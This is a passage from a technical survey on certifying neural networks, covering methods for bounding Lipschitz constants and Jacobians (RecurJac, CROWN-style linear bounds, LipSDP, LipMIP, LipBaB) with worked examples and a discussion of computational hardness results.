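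The lower lines give a looser bound, $f(x) \ge x_1 + x_2/2$, which can be as low as $-1.5$, although $f$ is never negative. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 also stays below the ReLU, and a slope of 0 would have given the correct minimum of 0.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

The same paper's second method, Fast-Lip, uses these limits to bound the Jacobian. It finds the worst activation pattern for each entry separately, which avoids a search through exponentially many patterns. With one hidden layer, the upper bound on an entry is the sum of the terms from always-on neurons and the positive terms from uncertain neurons. The lower bound adds the negative terms from uncertain neurons instead of the positive ones. For the small network, this gives a Lipschitz bound of 6, the same as interval arithmetic.

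In deeper networks, Fast-Lip bounds the Jacobian of some of the layers, then treats those bounds as unrelated intervals when it adds the next layer. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) delays treating them as unrelated. Suppose the output's derivative with respect to each of two always-on neurons is the same number $J$ in $[1, 2]$, and the neurons' weights from one input are 3 and $-3$. Their contributions to the output's derivative with respect to that input cancel, since $3J - 3J = 0$. Fast-Lip would compute $[3, 6] - [3, 6] = [-3, 3]$, while RecurJac gets 0.

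RecurJac can use linear bounds whenever the sign of $J$ is certain. If $J$ is never negative and an uncertain ReLU multiplies it by a slope $s$, then $sJ$ is largest at $s = 1$ and smallest at $s = 0$, whatever the exact value of $J$. The algorithm therefore fixes the slope at its worst value and merges the weights on either side of the neuron into one matrix. This leaves the same problem for a network with one fewer layer, which the algorithm solves recursively. For a network with $H$ layers, RecurJac takes at most $H$ times as long as Fast-Lip. If $J$ could have either sign, the worst slope depends on $J$, and RecurJac uses constant limits instead.

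The RecurJac paper also improves the margin certificate. A Lipschitz bound for a box of radius $R$ applies the steepest slope in the box to the whole path from the centre, even though the first part of the path stays inside smaller boxes with smaller constants. If $L(t)$ is a bound for the box of radius $t$, then

$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \;\le\; \int_0^R L(t)\,dt$$

for every $x$ in the box of radius $R$. In the first section's example with a margin of 0.6, the local constant was 3 up to a radius of 0.18 and 4 just beyond it, so the ordinary certificate stopped at 0.18. With the integral, the first 0.18 uses up 0.54 of the margin. The remaining 0.06 lasts for another 0.015 at a slope of 4. This certifies a radius of 0.195, close to the true radius of 0.2.

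### Straight lines for an uncertain ReLU

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies linear bound propagation to the backward pass. Software for training networks stores a network as a graph of operations. The method adds the operations that compute the Clarke Jacobian and its norm to this graph, then bounds the norm as if it were the output of a larger network.

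The new operation in this graph is the product of a Jacobian entry $J$ and the slope $s$ of an uncertain ReLU. If $J$ is positive, $sJ$ lies between 0 and $J$. If $J$ is negative, it lies between $J$ and 0. In both cases,

$$\min(J, 0) \;\le\; sJ \;\le\; \max(J, 0).$$

The upper limit is a ReLU of $J$, and the lower limit is the same shape turned upside down and back to front. Now suppose $J$ lies in $[L, U]$, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive. RecurJac uses the constants $L$ and $U$ as limits for $sJ$. Shi and colleagues instead join the ends of each exact limit with a straight line:

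$$\frac{L\,(U - J)}{U - L} \;\le\; sJ \;\le\; \frac{U\,(J - L)}{U - L}.$$

They proved that every other valid line is looser for all $J$ strictly between $L$ and $U$. The upper limit is convex, so a line that lies above it at both ends can't fall below the line joining those ends. The lower limit is concave, so the same argument applies with the inequalities reversed.

For $J$ in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, the lines are $0.5J - 0.75$ and $0.5J + 0.75$:

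| $J$ | Exact range of $sJ$ | Constants | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.5$ | $[-1.5, 0]$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[-1.5, 0]$ |
| 0 | 0 | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[-0.75, 0.75]$ |
| 1.5 | $[0, 1.5]$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[0, 1.5]$ |

The lines are half as far apart as the constants. They also still contain $J$, so terms with $J$ can cancel later in the calculation. To see this effect, we can add a second hidden layer to the small network:

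$$g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(f(x) - 2\bigr) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(f(x) + 1\bigr).$$

On the box $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, the first of the new ReLUs is uncertain and the second is always on. The derivative of $g$ with respect to $f$ is therefore 3 times an uncertain slope, minus 1.5. Call it $J$; it lies in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the slopes of the two ReLUs inside $f$,

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1} = 4\,r_1 J - r_2 (2J).$$

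Constants limit this to $4 \cdot 1.5 + 3 = 9$. With straight lines, $r_1 J$ is at most $0.5J + 0.75$ and $r_2(2J)$ is at least $J - 1.5$, so

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1} \;\le\; 4(0.5J + 0.75) - (J - 1.5) \;=\; J + 4.5 \;\le\; 6,$$

which is exact. By the same steps, the limit for the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 3 instead of 4.5, and the lower limits mirror the upper ones. The Lipschitz bound in the max norm is therefore 9 with lines and 13.5 with constants. The layer product bound is 67.5, and the true local constant is 7.5.

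The norm at the end of the graph also needs a linear bound, because it sums absolute values. For example, if an entry $J$ lies in $[-1, 3]$, then $|J| \le 0.5J + 1.5$, whereas a constant bound would be 3 over the whole interval. The method suits the max norm because it bounds each neuron separately, and Shi and colleagues warn that the results may be much looser in the Euclidean norm. They also found the method hard to extend to networks with tens of convolutional layers.

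### Splitting on uncertain ReLUs

The bound of 9 for $g$ is still too large, because the two derivatives reach 6 and 3 under different activation patterns. Branch and bound can separate these patterns. The verifier picks an uncertain ReLU and computes one bound with its slope fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1. The larger of the two is a valid bound for the whole box. The verifier then splits the case with the loosest bound, and continues until no uncertain ReLUs remain or time runs out.

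For $g$, a single split on the first ReLU inside $f$ is enough:

- If it is off, the derivatives are $-r_2(2J)$ and $r_2(2J)$. Neither exceeds 3 in absolute value, so the bound is 6.
- If it is on, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $4J - r_2(2J)$. This lies between $3J - 1.5$ and $3J + 1.5$, so its absolute value is at most 6. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-J + r_2(2J)$, where $J$ cancels and leaves at most 1.5. The bound is 7.5.

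The larger value, 7.5, is the true Lipschitz constant. With constant limits, the same split would not improve the bound, because when the ReLU is on, the terms $4J$ and $r_2(2J)$ still get separate limits of 6 and 3, and the total stays at 13.5.

In a larger network, the order of the splits matters. Shi and colleagues score each uncertain ReLU by the area between its two lines, $\tfrac12(U - L)^2$, multiplied by the coefficient of its product in the current bound. A high score means fixing the ReLU could remove a lot of slack. On a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, branching cut the average bound from 688 to 397 in under a minute. On a convolutional network, it improved the bound by less than 1%.

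### Proving that an output only rises

The bounds on individual Jacobian entries are useful even if we don't compute the norm. As in Meyer's method, we can use their signs to show that an output rises or falls with a given input throughout a region.

Shi and colleagues used these bounds to test a four-layer network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. It was trained on the Adult dataset, which contains census records labelled by whether the person has a high income. A user might want the predicted chance of a high income to rise with education. For each of 100 people, they varied each of five numerical features in turn over its full range in the data, held the other features fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income output. The table shows the share of people for whom each method proved that the output always rises with the feature.

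| Feature | RecurJac | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved for any person that the output always falls. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the test can't establish that, because a proof may be missing either because the output both rises and falls or only because the bounds are too loose. Tighter lines raised every figure in the table for the same network, so loose bounds caused at least some of RecurJac's failures.

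The RecurJac paper used the same idea to look for regions without stationary points, where all the partial derivatives of an output would be 0. If one derivative keeps the same sign throughout a region, the region has no stationary points. In a two-layer network, RecurJac ruled them out for the entire input space. As the depth grew to ten layers, it could rule them out only within a steadily smaller average radius around images of the digit 1. Part of that decline may come from bounds that loosen with depth.

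### Sigmoids in the backward pass

A sigmoid multiplies a Jacobian entry by a slope between 0 and 1/4, and limits on the logit narrow this range to some interval $[a, b]$. The product then satisfies

$$\min(aJ, bJ) \;\le\; sJ \;\le\; \max(aJ, bJ).$$

Each limit again consists of two straight pieces that meet at $J = 0$, so Shi and colleagues join its ends with a straight line, as before. For a logit in $[2, 3]$, the slope lies in $[0.045, 0.105]$. If $J$ is in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, the lines are about $0.075J - 0.045$ and $0.075J + 0.045$, 0.09 apart. RecurJac's constant bounds are $-0.157$ and $0.157$, which are 3.5 times as far apart.

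The lines' advantage over the constant bounds grows as the logit's interval shrinks. When $a = b$, both lines give the exact value, $sJ = aJ$, while the constant bounds still differ if $J$ is uncertain. The lines help only in networks with at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, every $J$ is a fixed output weight, so they don't improve on the chain-rule formula from the section on sigmoid slopes.

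### Straight lines around the sigmoid

To bound the logits in deeper layers, the verifier also has to enclose the sigmoid between two lines. The sigmoid is convex for negative logits and concave for positive ones. If the logit is always negative, the chord between the two endpoints is the upper line and any tangent can serve as the lower one. If the logit is always positive, the chord is the lower line and any tangent can serve as the upper one.

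When the interval contains 0, the chord may cross the curve, so *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced the verifier CROWN, uses two tangents instead. The upper line passes through the left endpoint of the curve and is tangent to it at a positive logit, while the lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent at a negative logit. On $[-2, 2]$, the upper line is $0.204z + 0.527$.

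That line stays close to the curve, but it is not always the best choice. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* with two sigmoids whose logits both lie in $[-2, 2]$. The task is to prove that the difference between two class scores is always positive. The lines that enclose the smallest area give a lower bound of $-0.079$ on the difference, so the proof fails. Tangents at the endpoints raise the bound to 0.177, and the proof succeeds. Using endpoint tangents for one neuron and smallest-area lines for the other raises it to 0.307.

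The upper tangent at the right endpoint is $0.105z + 0.671$:

| Logit | Sigmoid | Small-area upper line | Endpoint tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.935 | 0.881 |

The small-area line is better in the middle, but it overshoots the sigmoid's maximum. If the worst input for the whole network puts this logit at 2, the endpoint tangent gives the tighter bound. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) had already reported that tighter lines around the neurons can loosen the final bound. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared three existing tools on 20 networks and found that none was best on all 20. They also proved that their choice of lines is optimal for the whole network if no weights after the first layer are negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign, but ordinary networks rarely meet both conditions.

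Since the best lines depend on the rest of the network, a verifier can tune them for each problem. For an uncertain ReLU it adjusts the slope of the lower line between 0 and 1, the freedom that Fast-Lin left unused. Every slope in that range is sound, so the verifier can follow the gradient of the final bound and stop at any time. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived a counterpart for the sigmoid. A tangent with slope $\alpha$ touches the curve at

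$$z = \pm\cosh^{-1}\!\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\alpha} - 1\Bigr),$$

with the plus sign for an upper line and the minus sign for a lower one. Its intercept is $\sigma(z) - \alpha z$, so the slope is the only number to tune. On $[-2, 2]$, the upper line's slope can range from 0.105 to 0.204, and the two upper lines in the table are the extremes.

On random networks with 500 or more neurons per layer, these tuned lines gave final bounds up to about 1% tighter than α-CROWN, a version of CROWN with tunable lines, and took much less time. On the smallest networks, the bounds ranged from 28% tighter to 33% looser. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the losses to their starting limits for the logits, which came from interval bound propagation. If those limits are too far apart, even the best line gives a loose bound.

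### Branching on curved functions

Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes each half exactly linear, but a sigmoid stays curved however often the verifier splits it, so where to split it is less obvious. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that chooses which neuron to split and where. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the international competition for neural network verifiers in 2023 and 2024.

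To choose cutting points, GenBaB goes through a grid of possible intervals before verification starts. For each interval, it finds the cut that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores that cut in a table. Building the table takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, and the verifier can then use it for any number of inputs.

GenBaB chooses the neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Recomputing the bound for every candidate would be too slow, so GenBaB updates only the lines directly after the candidate neuron, then uses a stored linear bound to express that neuron in terms of the inputs.

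Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images that, at a radius of 1/255, plain CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, branching raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 out of 100. With 500 neurons per layer, the number rose only from 16 to 24. Most of the gain on the smaller network came from choosing the right neuron. A simpler rule that always cut in the middle gave 34 proofs, the new rule for choosing neurons gave 57, and the table of cutting points added one more. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for handwritten digits, branching added no proofs because the initial bounds were usually too loose on the remaining images.

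GenBaB can also branch on the inputs of a multiplication, so it covers networks with gates. The backward pass of a sigmoid network consists of multiplications and sigmoid slopes, so in principle the same approach could tighten bounds on its Jacobian. But Shi, Jin and colleagues tested it only on properties of the outputs, and a cut that tightens the bounds on a sigmoid's values can fail to tighten those on its slope. For example, cutting the logit interval $[-2, 2]$ at 0 reduces the area between the best bounding lines by about a quarter, but the slope still ranges from 0.105 to 0.25 on each half.

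## Bounding neurons jointly, exact values, and computational hardness

The linear bounds on the Jacobian still enclose each uncertain neuron separately. A semidefinite program can instead bound all of a network's neurons jointly. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, called LipSDP. It gives a global Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

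### One inequality for each neuron

Compare two inputs to the network. Let $\Delta z$ be the resulting change in a neuron's pre-activation and $\Delta a$ the change in its output. If the slope of the activation function always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then $\Delta a$ lies between $\alpha\,\Delta z$ and $\beta\,\Delta z$, so

$$(\Delta a - \alpha\,\Delta z)(\beta\,\Delta z - \Delta a) \;\ge\; 0.$$

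A ReLU has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives $\Delta a(\Delta z - \Delta a) \ge 0$. A sigmoid has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1/4$. Unlike the layer product bound, this inequality rules out an output that rises when the input falls.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and adds them all up. It looks for multipliers and a number $\rho$ such that

$$\rho\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\Delta a_i - \alpha\,\Delta z_i)(\beta\,\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i)$$

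for every choice of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta a_i$, including choices that the network cannot produce. For the changes it can produce, the right-hand side is never negative, so $\lVert\Delta f\rVert \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert$.

Both sides are quadratic, so the condition comes down to a single matrix. For one hidden layer with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and with the multipliers on the diagonal of $T$, it is

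$$\begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\,W_1^\top T W_1 - \rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\,W_1^\top T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Its entries depend linearly on $\rho$ and the multipliers. Finding the smallest $\rho$ is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which standard solvers exist. (They return rounded numbers, so a rigorous verifier has to check the final matrix.)

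The small network is simple enough to check by hand. Let the inputs change by $p$ and $q$ and the two ReLU outputs by $a$ and $b$. With multipliers 1 and 6.8 and $\rho = 17$,

$$\begin{aligned} 17(p^2+q^2) - (a+2b)^2 \;=\;& 2a(4p-q-a) + 13.6\,b(-p+q-b) \\ &+ 17\bigl(p-\tfrac{4}{17}a+0.4b\bigr)^2 + 17\bigl(q+\tfrac{1}{17}a-0.4b\bigr)^2 + 4.16\,b^2. \end{aligned}$$

The first two terms on the right are the ReLU inequalities, and the rest are squares, so the left-hand side is never negative. The Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12, which is the true Euclidean constant. LipSDP-Layer, a version that needs less computation, uses the same multiplier for every neuron in a layer.

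| Bound for the small network | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|
| Layer product | 9.62 |
| Split ReLU | 5.93 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 5.68 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 4.12 |
| True constant | 4.12 |

Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoids divides the LipSDP bound by four, to 1.03. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's slope range as $[0, 1]$, which is valid but makes the bound for one hidden layer four times larger than necessary.

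LipSDP is not always exact. The biases do not appear in the matrix, so the program cannot account for which activation patterns occur. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $x - 1$ and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but LipSDP gives 2, the slope the network would have if both ReLUs were active at the same time.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) compares the LipSDP bound with the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, whether or not those patterns occur. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ (about 1.25) times this norm. Any looseness beyond that factor comes from including patterns that no input produces.

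The max norm is harder to handle. Multiplying a Euclidean bound for a single output by the square root of the number of inputs gives a max-norm bound, because a step of max norm 1 can have that Euclidean length. This gives 5.83 for the small network, but the factor is 28 for a 28-by-28 image. Wang and colleagues therefore derived a semidefinite program directly for the max norm. It gives about 5.002 for the small network, where the true value is 5. For networks with one hidden layer, the program's bound is never more than 1.783 times the largest value over all patterns.

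### The version that couples neurons

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version, LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for every pair of neurons. It treats the difference between two neurons as if it were a single neuron. For two ReLUs the extra inequality is

$$(\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2)\bigl((\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2) - (\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2)\bigr) \;\ge\; 0.$$

This inequality is false. Suppose both pre-activations rise by 1 while the first neuron stays active and the second stays inactive. The outputs change by 1 and 0, so the left-hand side is $1 \cdot (0 - 1) = -1$.

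The mistake is in the proof's last step. A lemma establishes the inequality for two points on the same curve, where the line joining them has a slope within the allowed range. The proof then measures each neuron's change from its own starting point, which shifts the curve. If one ReLU starts on the flat part and the other on the steep part, the shifted curves differ, and the lemma no longer applies.

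The error can lead to a false certificate. Take the ramp

$$r(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 2 at $x = 1$ and is flat on either side. Its two pre-activations always change by the same amount, so the extra inequality becomes $-(\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2)^2 \ge 0$. That forces $\Delta r$ to be 0. LipSDP-Network then certifies every positive number as a Lipschitz bound, although the true constant is 1.

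According to Wang and colleagues, Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that LipSDP-Network can fail to give an upper bound. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron, has no inequalities between neurons and is sound. Wang and colleagues rederived it for one hidden layer as the dual of a relaxed search over activation patterns. The main comparisons in the original paper used LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, so the error does not affect them.

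### Larger networks

With several hidden layers, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the program soon becomes too large to solve. Fazlyab and colleagues cut deep networks into pieces of a few layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. Each cut reintroduces some of the looseness of the layer product bound.

Later methods exploit the zeros in the matrix. In LipSDP-Neuron each layer interacts only with the layers next to it, so the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and immediately beside it, which is an example of chordal sparsity. A matrix with this pattern has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, that also have no positive eigenvalue. A solver can therefore work with the smaller matrices and get the same bound.

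We can also eliminate the layers one at a time, as in solving a system of linear equations. For a ReLU network with $\ell$ hidden layers, divide all the multipliers by $\rho$, call the resulting diagonal matrices $T_1, \dots, T_\ell$, and compute

$$S_1 = 2T_1 - T_1 W_1 W_1^\top T_1, \qquad S_k = 2T_k - T_k W_k\, S_{k-1}^{-1}\, W_k^\top T_k.$$

If all eigenvalues of every $S_k$ are positive, the square root of $\lVert W_{\ell+1}\, S_\ell^{-1}\, W_{\ell+1}^\top \rVert$ is a Lipschitz bound. For the small network, the scaled multipliers are 1/17 and 0.4, and the norm is again 17.

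ECLipsE (2024) chooses the multipliers one layer at a time by solving a semidefinite program no larger than that layer. A faster variant replaces this program with a formula. Fixing the early multipliers before reaching the later layers can loosen the bound, but the bound remains sound.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the approach to slope ranges that differ between neurons, so it can use limits on the pre-activations in a region. On the box of radius 0.1 around $(0.5, 1.1)$, both ReLUs of the small network are always on, so their slope ranges shrink to the single value 1. The Euclidean bound then drops from 4.12 to the exact local constant, $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$.

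### Exact values for ReLU networks

A ReLU network has finitely many gradients, so an algorithm can in principle find the largest one that occurs. Jordan and Dimakis did this with LipMIP, which writes the forward and backward passes as a mixed-integer program, meaning one that maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

LipMIP gives each uncertain ReLU a variable $s$ that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If the pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, the constraint

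$$l(1-s) \;\le\; z \;\le\; u\,s$$

ties $s$ to the sign of $z$. The backward pass has to multiply a Jacobian entry $J$ by $s$. A product of two variables is not linear, but if $J$ lies in $[L, U]$, then linear constraints can force a new variable $v$ to equal $sJ$:

$$L s \le v \le U s, \qquad J - U(1-s) \le v \le J - L(1-s).$$

The first pair gives $v = 0$ when $s = 0$, and the second pair gives $v = J$ when $s = 1$. The limits $l$, $u$, $L$ and $U$ come from a quick bounding pass like Fast-Lip's.

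The solver first lets every $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is a sound upper bound. It then fixes the variables one by one, as in branch and bound, until the upper bound equals the largest gradient norm it has found. Stopping early still gives a valid Lipschitz bound.

On the box $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$, the first step already solves the small network. The gradient's entries are $4s_1 - 2s_2$, which lies in $[-2, 4]$, and $-s_1 + 2s_2$, which lies in $[-1, 2]$. The relaxed program bounds the absolute value of an entry $J$ by $\tfrac13 J + \tfrac83$ for the first entry and $\tfrac13 J + \tfrac43$ for the second. The $s_2$ terms cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum is $s_1 + 4$, which is at most 5.

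LipMIP is exact for networks in general position but can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of others. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, illustrate this with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from above. At $x = 1$ both pre-activations are 0, so the constraints allow both ReLUs to be on, and the program returns 2 instead of 1. They also consider a program that keeps every pre-activation some minimum distance away from 0. It gives the correct value of 1 here, but in general only a lower bound. For the ramp $r$, a minimum distance above 1 excludes the whole steep part, and the program returns 0.

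LipMIP's constraints suit norms built from absolute values. Sbihi and colleagues extended the formulation to the Euclidean norm by allowing quadratic constraints and a quadratic objective. They derived the programs but did not test them numerically.

LipBaB (2021) reaches exact values without a mixed-integer solver. It bounds the Jacobian with interval arithmetic, splits the region with the largest bound by the sign of an uncertain pre-activation, and repeats. For the small network on the same box, the interval bound is 6. Splitting on the first ReLU gives a bound of 5 where it is on and 4 where it is off. Splitting the region with bound 5 on the second ReLU gives regions with bounds 3 and 5, and the one with bound 5 has no uncertain ReLU left. The search can stop there because no other region has a larger bound. Splittgerber's *ExLipBaB* extends this method to other piecewise linear activation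 functions.

Neither method carries over directly to sigmoids. LipMIP can turn $sJ$ into linear constraints only because $s$ is 0 or 1. A sigmoid's slope varies continuously, so its product with $J$ and its relation to the logit both remain nonlinear. A verifier could enclose the sigmoid between piecewise linear functions, but this would give only an upper bound on the constant. LipBaB relies on reaching regions where the Jacobian is constant, which sigmoid networks generally don't have. Splitting can still bring the bound arbitrarily close to the true constant, as in Zhou and colleagues' lipDT.

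### How hard the problem is

LipMIP and LipBaB can both take exponential time, and an exact method that is always fast probably doesn't exist. An algorithm is called efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient algorithm can check a proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

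Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Sbihi and colleagues note that this holds even for networks with one hidden layer. These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm for approximating the constant. For the max norm and the 1-norm, however, Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation is computationally hard in the worst case.

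Their proof turns a problem about graphs into a network. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and finding the size of the largest one is a classic hard problem. For a graph with $n$ vertices, the network has $n$ inputs, and it computes its output in three steps:

1. Clip each input to between $-1$ and 1, using the ramp from above: $\psi(x) = r(x) - 1$.
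2. For each vertex $i$ with $d_i$ neighbours, compute the pre-activation
$$I_i = \psi(x_i) - \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \psi(x_j) - (d_i + 1 - \epsilon),$$
where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.
3. Output the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_i)/(d_i + 1)$ over all vertices.

The neuron for vertex $i$ is active only if $x_i$ is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to $-1$. Two neighbouring vertices can't both meet this condition, so the vertices with active neurons form an independent set. Each active neuron contributes $d_i + 1$ gradient entries of size $1/(d_i + 1)$, which add up to 1. The contributions never cancel, because they are all positive for an input near 1 and all negative for an input near $-1$. The Lipschitz constant in the max norm is therefore exactly the size of the largest independent set.

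For example, take a path of three vertices, whose largest independent set consists of the two ends. For inputs close enough to $(1, -1, 1)$, both end neurons are active and the gradient is $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$. The absolute values of its entries add up to 2. Near $(-1, 1, -1)$, only the middle neuron is active, and the sum is 1.

The Lipschitz constant of such a network always lies between 1 and $n$, so the trivial bound $n$ is too large by at most a factor of $n$. Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-c}$, for any fixed $c > 0$, which is hardly better than the trivial bound. This limit applies to the layer product bound, interval arithmetic and LipSDP, though networks trained on real data may be much easier to bound than networks built from hard graphs.

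The factor in their theorem depends on the number of inputs, but their discussion describes it as the size of the whole network. The construction doesn't support that stronger reading, because a graph with $n$ vertices can have about $n^2/2$ edges, and each edge adds weights to the network. A factor close to $n$ may therefore be only about the square root of the number of weights.

The same construction shows that proving a bound is harder than disproving one. To disprove a claimed Lipschitz bound, it is enough to find a single input where the gradient is steeper than the bound allows. Jordan and Dimakis showed that deciding whether a number is a valid bound is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Unless NP equals coNP, some true bounds have no proof short enough to check efficiently.

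### The refuted assumption

Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true, and it says that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes time

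$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

up to a polynomial factor, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports. A machine-checked proof accompanied the result, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

Jordan and Dimakis's theorem is vacuous as stated, because it assumes a hypothesis that has been refuted, but its proof never uses that hypothesis. The only hardness result the appendix borrows is David Zuckerman's 2007 theorem on independent sets and the equivalent problem of finding cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all connected to each other. Zuckerman proved that approximating the size of the largest clique within a factor of $n^{1-c}$ is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis's theorem therefore holds if P differs from NP. The refutation doesn't settle whether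 P differs from NP, so it doesn't affect Virmaux and Scaman's result either.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kinks are flat surfaces that cut the input space into regions. With $d$ inputs and $n$ ReLUs, the number of regions grows at most like $n^d$. Two inputs and 100 ReLUs give at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than $2^{100}$, so a program can list them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that no algorithm can keep the power of $n$ fixed as $d$ grows. It proves that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so such an algorithm would also find cliques of size $k$ in a graph in time where the power of the number of vertices doesn't grow with $k$. The paper proves similar hardness for approximating the constant in networks with at least two hidden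 layers, and also proves that all these problems are NP-hard.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to strengthen results of this kind by implying that no such algorithm for cliques exists and, more precisely, that the power of $n$ must grow in proportion to $k$. Running-time lower bounds that rely on either implication, such as a claim that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method, no longer have a proof. They may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The W[1]-hardness and NP-hardness proofs remain valid.

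Bill Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests instead the weaker assumption that, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $O(2^{n^c})$. This would still imply that P differs from NP, and therefore that the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis holds.

Another result in this area has become stronger. The guarantee of 1.783 for Wang and colleagues' max-norm program comes from Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value was unknown when they wrote but which lies below 1.783. Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that, for the matrix problem behind this program, doing better than Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. OpenAI proved that conjecture in 2026, with a formalisation in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. The limit now needs only the assumption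 that P differs from NP. (The corresponding limit of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ for the Euclidean norm never needed the conjecture.)

The refutation changes nothing for anyone running LipMIP or LipBaB. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use. The algorithm also doesn't speed up problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic into logical clauses adds too many variables as well.

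## Checking a grid of points and extrapolating between them

The margin certificate from the first section uses a Lipschitz bound to prove that a property holds for inputs near one point. To prove a property throughout a larger region, a verifier can evaluate the function on a grid of points and use the bound to extend the results to the inputs between them.

Suppose the verifier has to show that a function $g$ is never negative in a region. Four conditions are enough:

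1. Every input in the region lies within distance $h$ of a grid point.
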